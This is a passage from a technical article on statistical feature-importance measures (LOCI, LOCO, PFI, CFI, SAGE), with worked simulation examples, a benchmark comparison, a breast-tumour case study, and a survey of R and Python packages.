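These conditions concern population values, and no fitted model is exactly optimal, so the later steps matter as much as the choice of row.

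### What squared loss misses

Cross-entropy appears often in the last column because squared loss detects only changes in the mean of Y, as in the earlier severity-score example. Ewald and colleagues illustrate this with a target whose mean is X_2 and whose variance is X_1. They make X_1 standard normal, so the variance would be negative half the time, but the example works with any positive spread.

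Suppose X_1 is a fair coin independent of X_2, and Y is X_2 plus normal noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 when X_1 = 0 and 3 when X_1 = 1. The best prediction under squared loss is X_2 in both cases, so LOCI, LOCO, PFI, CFI and the SAGE value of X_1 are all zero. But given X_2, X_1 carries about 0.27 bits of information about Y. A doctor could use a marker like this to identify patients whose blood pressure readings vary widely, even though it would not change their expected blood pressure.

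Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that their definition leaves out such features, but argue that a predictive model doesn't capture them anyway. That is true of a model that outputs one number per case, but a model that outputs a distribution can capture them. The loss then has to be a *strictly proper scoring rule*, such as cross-entropy, meaning that only the true conditional distribution minimises it.

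If modelling the whole distribution is too difficult, an analyst can use the fitted model's squared errors as a new target. In the example, the average squared error is 1 for one value of X_1 and 9 for the other, so LOCI for the new target is 16.

If the noise is independent of the features, a LOCO of zero for optimal models rules out an association given all other features, even under squared loss. This doesn't hold for smaller conditioning sets. If Y = X_1 X_2, with both features independent and standard normal, the mean of Y given X_1 is always 0. LOCI is therefore zero for X_1, although Y varies more when X_1 is far from 0.

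### What the wrong kind of model credits

Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which the loss is adequate but the model is not. X_1 is uniform between −1 and 1, X_2 is its square, and Y = X_2. X_1 determines X_2, so X_2 adds no information. But a linear model with only X_1 can do no better than predict the mean of Y, 1/3, so removing X_2 raises the squared loss from 0 to 4/45 (about 0.089), the whole variance of Y. If the model could square X_1, the LOCO of X_2 would be zero.

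The earlier double robustness example, in which one feature was a noisy copy of another's square, had the same problem. LOCO for linear models wrongly assigned importance to the copy, and PFI would do the same. CFI did not, but all three give zero to the original feature as long as the model is linear, because such a model doesn't use it.

The usual check of the full model's accuracy would not reveal the problem. In the example from Raskutti and colleagues, the full linear model predicts perfectly, and only the model refitted without X_2 predicts poorly. An analyst who uses LOCO should therefore compare several kinds of model, each with and without the feature. If a flexible model loses much less accuracy than a linear one when X_2 is removed, the linear model's LOCO score mostly reflects the limits of linear models.

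### Checking the fit and the uncertainty

Analysts should compute importance scores on data not used to train the model. Ewald and colleagues cite a demonstration that pure noise features can look important on the training data. Comparing models that predict about equally well also helps, since their scores may differ. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite a recent result that averaging such models' predictions before computing importance is generally better than averaging their separate scores.

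How far to push accuracy is an open question. The guarantees in the table require optimal models, which favours large ensembles. But Ewald and colleagues worry that such ensembles contain almost unconstrained interactions between features, and say the consequences for importance scores need more study.

An interval around a score may cover only part of the uncertainty. Repeating the shuffling or redrawing shows how much the score depends on those random draws, and a larger test set reduces the error in measuring one model's loss. Neither shows how much the score would change with a different training sample, because that requires refitting the model. *Feature Importance Methods for Global Explanations* (mlr-org, 2026), the manual for the R package xplainfi, warns that the package's standard errors for SAGE cover only the uncertainty from randomly ordering the features, for one fixed model.

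Refitting on repeated random splits of one table introduces another problem, because the training sets overlap and the resulting scores are not independent. The *Nadeau–Bengio correction* allows for this. With K splits, it estimates the variance of the average score as

(1/K + n_test/n_train) × the variance of the K scores

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of rows for testing and training. The uncorrected formula has only the 1/K. With 15 splits that each train on two-thirds of the rows, the corrected standard error is about 2.9 times the uncorrected one. The manual recommends this correction for PFI with about 15 splits, and calls its use with LOCO or SAGE experimental.

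A test can give a tiny p-value to a feature that is unrelated to the target, as an example from Burk and colleagues shows. Using their simulated data with Y = 2X_1 + X_3 + noise, they refitted a random forest without each feature and applied a rank test to the differences in loss. X_4, which is unrelated to every other variable, got an adjusted p-value of 2 × 10⁻³³. The forest without X_4 probably did predict worse, because removing any feature makes the trees more random. By default, the software considers √p of the p features at each split, rounded down, which is two out of four but only one out of three. A test based on CFI, which keeps the same forest, gave X_4 a p-value of 0.40.

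Adding a column of random numbers to the table is a simple way to catch this kind of error. If that column also gets a significant score, the test is detecting something other than an association.

Some tests shuffle the target instead of the feature. *PIMP*, for example, refits the model many times to shuffled targets and compares the real PFI with the resulting scores. Shuffling Y removes its associations with all the features at once. A significant result is therefore evidence of some association between Y and the features, but it does not show which kind X_j has.

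Testing many features also produces false positives by chance. If none of ten markers matters and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 40%. Burk and colleagues recommend controlling that chance, for instance with the Bonferroni–Holm method, when the aim is to confirm a finding. For exploratory work, they consider controlling the false discovery rate often enough, for instance with the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

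### A worked example with five features

Ewald and colleagues built an example in which the right answers are known. X_1, X_3 and X_5 are independent standard normal features. X_2 is a nearly exact copy of X_1, X_4 is X_3 plus some noise, and

Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4 X_5 + ε

They write the noise in both X_4 and Y as N(0, 0.1), without saying whether 0.1 is the variance or the standard deviation. Their results show that 0.1 is the standard deviation. If it were the variance, no model could be expected to achieve a squared error below 0.1, but their linear model achieved 0.0103. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise variance is 0.01 and the variance of Y is 3.03, so an error of 0.0103 gives an R² of 0.9966, the value they report.

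To find LOCI, we average Y over everything except one feature. The best prediction is then that feature itself, so the scores for X_3, X_4 and X_5 are their variances, which are 1, 1.01 and 1.

For LOCO, it helps to write the optimal prediction in two ways:

m(X) = X_5 + X_4 (1 + X_5) = X_4 + X_5 (1 + X_4)

When X_4 is removed, its best substitute is X_3, which differs from it by noise with a variance of 0.01. The first form multiplies this noise by 1 + X_5, whose mean square is 2, so LOCO for X_4 is 0.02. No other feature can substitute for X_5, which has a variance of 1. The second form multiplies X_5 by 1 + X_4, whose mean square is 2.01, so LOCO for X_5 is 2.01. LOCO for X_3 is 0, because the model still has X_4.

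| Feature | LOCI | LOCO | PFI of the optimal model | SAGE value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 and X_2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X_3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| X_4 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 4.04 | 0.68 |
| X_5 | 1 | 2.01 | 4.02 | 1.67 |

Conditioning on a chosen set of features gives yet another value. Given only X_5, X_3 reduces the loss by 2, twice as much as when no other feature is known, because the interaction can be used once X_5 is known.

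Ewald and colleagues state that only X_5 is associated with Y given all the other features. X_4 is too, because X_3 is only a noisy substitute for it. The LOCO score for X_4 is about 1% of the score for X_5, so it would be almost invisible in their plots, which scale each score relative to the most important feature.

Whether 0.02 is small depends on what it is compared with. The lowest achievable squared error is 0.03 without X_4 and 0.01 with it, so dropping the feature triples the error. The relative size of two scores also depends on the loss. Under squared error, the score for X_4 is a hundredth of that for X_5, but under cross-entropy it is about a fifth, because X_4 adds about 0.61 bits given the other features and X_5 adds about 3.1 bits. A report should therefore include the error with and without the feature, as in "Given the other four features, X_4 reduces the squared error from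 0.03 to 0.01."

### What the fitted models got right and wrong

Ewald and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from this example and used 70% to train two models. One was a linear model with all pairwise interactions, which can represent the true equation. The other was a random forest with default settings, whose squared error on the test data was 0.0189. This is 0.0089 above the noise, and that excess is nearly half of what X_4 adds to the other features, so the forest is not accurate enough to measure such a small contribution reliably.

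On the test data, LOCI correctly identified X_3, X_4 and X_5 as associated with Y on their own. CFI, LOCO and the surplus identified X_5. PFI identified X_4 and X_5 but not X_3, as we would expect from the table, because a good model uses X_4 instead.

This is also the simulation in which the fitted linear model contained the term 0.36x_1 − 0.36x_2, which gave X_1 and X_2 positive PFI. Shuffling X_1 makes this term add about 0.26 to the squared loss. Marginal SAGE's value function averages out X_2 but keeps 0.36x_1, which gives X_1 a value of about −0.13.

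If the noise in X_2 has a standard deviation of 0.001, then with 7,000 training rows the coefficient on the difference between X_1 and X_2 has a standard error of about 1.2, so a coefficient of 0.36 is not surprising. Another sample could easily have produced a coefficient of 1, and a PFI of about 2 for both features, with almost the same test accuracy. Fitting the model to several samples would show this instability. CFI avoids it because an X_1 redrawn given X_2 stays close to X_2, so the X_1 and X_2 terms still nearly cancel.

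### Ten kinds of data

Raskutti and colleagues compared eleven methods on data generated in ten ways. Each dataset had 18 features, of which six had a designed role and twelve were independent noise. They used sample sizes of 50, 500 and 5,000, with seven repetitions of each. For each method, they measured the share of the total score that went to features that were null in a given sense.

The table shows five of the ten. The middle columns give the true associations of the six designed features, and the last column lists errors about association given all other features.

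| Data | Associated alone | Associated given the rest | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: three pairs, each acting through an XOR of signs | none | all six | Correlation, lasso, LOCO, GCM and MinShap missed the signal |
| Proxies: three features and a noisy copy of each | all six | the three originals | Correlation credited the copies; MinShap gave every feature zero |
| Chains: two chains of three, where only the last link affects Y | all six | the two last links | SAGE and correlation credited the earlier links |
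| Redundant pairs: Y depends on the average of two near-copies | all six | all six, weakly | LOCO could not separate the signal from noise |
| Variance: three features set the mean of Y and three its spread | all six | all six | Squared loss cannot detect the three that set the spread |

Correlation correctly rejected its own null hypothesis for all six features in the proxies and chains, since each is associated with Y on its own. These rejections were wrong only for the other question. SAGE did worse than any other method on the chains. In the earlier three-link chain, with Shapley values of 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, the first two links received 39% of the total although they add nothing to the third. More data would not reduce that share, because these are the population values.

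LOCO failed on parity because the boosted trees did not learn the interactions, although its population value is positive for all six features. MinShap would fail there even with perfect estimation, since its population value is zero for both inputs to an XOR. On the proxies, MinShap's population values for the three originals were positive but small, and taking the minimum of many noisy values pushed its estimates down to zero. Knockoffs distinguished the originals from the proxies, and did so better as the sample grew.

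In each redundant pair, Y depends on the average of both members, including the copy's own noise, so the copy adds information even when the original is known. The paper's labels are therefore questionable, because they treat the copy as null given the original. If the noise has variance δ², LOCO is 2.25δ² for the copy and 2.25δ²/(1 + δ²) for the original, so the supposedly null feature scores slightly higher. PFI and the other methods that credited both members were right for this equation, even though dropping either member would hurt prediction only slightly.

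The design also makes some methods look better than they are. To avoid fitting errors, Raskutti and colleagues gave PFI and similar methods the true equation instead of a fitted model. This removes the kind of error that distorted PFI scores in the five-feature example. It also means that noise features score exactly zero, so even a tiny score for a designed feature counts as a success. One method they tested measures how much the average prediction varies with a feature. For a product of two independent features with mean zero, that average is flat in the population, as they point out, yet the method performed well on such products. In a finite sample the average is not exactly flat, so the method gives these features small scores, which are enough to rank them above the noise features.

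### Tumour types from molecular data

The same paper applies twelve methods to real data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour measurements. The task was to distinguish 362 ductal from 99 lobular breast tumours using 300 molecular features: 150 messenger RNAs, 100 microRNAs and 50 proteins. A random forest reached an AUROC of 0.770 on tumours held out from training.

MinShap gave all 300 features a score of zero. Many of the features are strongly correlated with each other, and the median feature's strongest correlation with any other was 0.72. The remaining methods differed mainly in how widely they spread importance, which accounted for 80.1% of the variation between their profiles. Correlation, GCM and LOCO spread it over many features, while others concentrated it on a few. Another 13.8% of the variation roughly matched the difference between methods that measure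 a feature's association with the target given the other features and methods that measure how a fitted model responds to each feature.

Three features show the second contrast:

- Beta-catenin, a protein, scored high on integrated gradients, which adds up how steeply a model's prediction changes with the feature. Knockoffs found no association given the other features.
- MIMAT0000267, a microRNA, had almost no effect on the model's average prediction, but scored high with lasso and knockoffs.
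- E-cadherin, another protein, received modest scores of both kinds.

E-cadherin is a useful check because pathologists already use its loss to help identify lobular tumours. Beta-catenin binds to E-cadherin where cells join, so its information may be largely redundant. That would explain why a model responds to it even though it adds little to the other features, but the analysis does not test this explanation.

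The case study shows that the choice of method can change which molecules a laboratory would follow up. It is weaker evidence that different null hypotheses cause the disagreement, because the methods also used different models. LOCO, SAGE and MinShap used boosted trees with a 70/30 split, which left only about 138 tumours for testing, around 30 of them lobular.

Raskutti and colleagues also took absolute values before comparing the methods. Random errors in LOCO are often negative, and taking absolute values makes them look like importance. The researchers suggest that LOCO's wide spread may mean most features contribute to the prediction, but random errors in 300 scores near zero would look much the same.

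### Software

Burk and colleagues compare the main packages in R and Python as of March 2026. The table condenses their comparison.

| Package | Language | Scores | Intervals or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| xplainfi | R | PFI, CFI, RFI, LOCO, groups of features, both kinds of SAGE | yes |
| vimp | R | LOCI, LOCO, groups of features, a Shapley average with refitting | yes |
| cpi | R | a test of CFI with knockoffs | yes |
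| fippy | Python | PFI, CFI, RFI, both kinds of SAGE | simple intervals |
| sage | Python | marginal SAGE; conditional SAGE with an extra model | not for the data-level question |
| iml, vip, DALEX | R | PFI | no |
| scikit-learn | Python | PFI | no |

PFI is the easiest score to find, which may be why analysts so often use it for the wrong questions. Ordinary statistical software is enough for measuring unconditional association. For association given other features, xplainfi covers the most methods. The vimp package is designed to estimate the population value, and it combines several kinds of model to approximate the optimal model. Names differ between packages. For example, vimp calls LOCI "marginal" importance and LOCO "conditional" importance.

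Users of CFI or RFI in xplainfi also have to choose how to redraw the feature. The Gaussian option is fast but works only for numeric features and can produce impossible values, such as a negative concentration. The default, an adversarial random forest, also handles categories but takes longer. Knockoffs always condition on all the other features, so they cannot be used to measure importance relative to a chosen panel. According to the manual, the tests of CFI are guaranteed to be valid only with a single split into training and test data, and bootstrap samples are inadvisable for random forests because copies of the same row can end up in both the training and test sets.

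The package includes a function that is meant to reproduce the five-feature example, but its documentation describes different data. The independent features are uniform between 0 and 1 instead of normal, and the noise in X_4 and Y has a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32. With those settings, LOCO would be 0.233 for X_4 and 0.203 for X_5, which reverses their order. The documentation also gives the correlation between X_3 and X_4 as about 0.94, but its formula implies 0.67. A noise standard deviation of 0.1 would give 0.94, and X_5 would then rank first again. Using the function to check other code therefore requires computing the population values from the data it actually generates.
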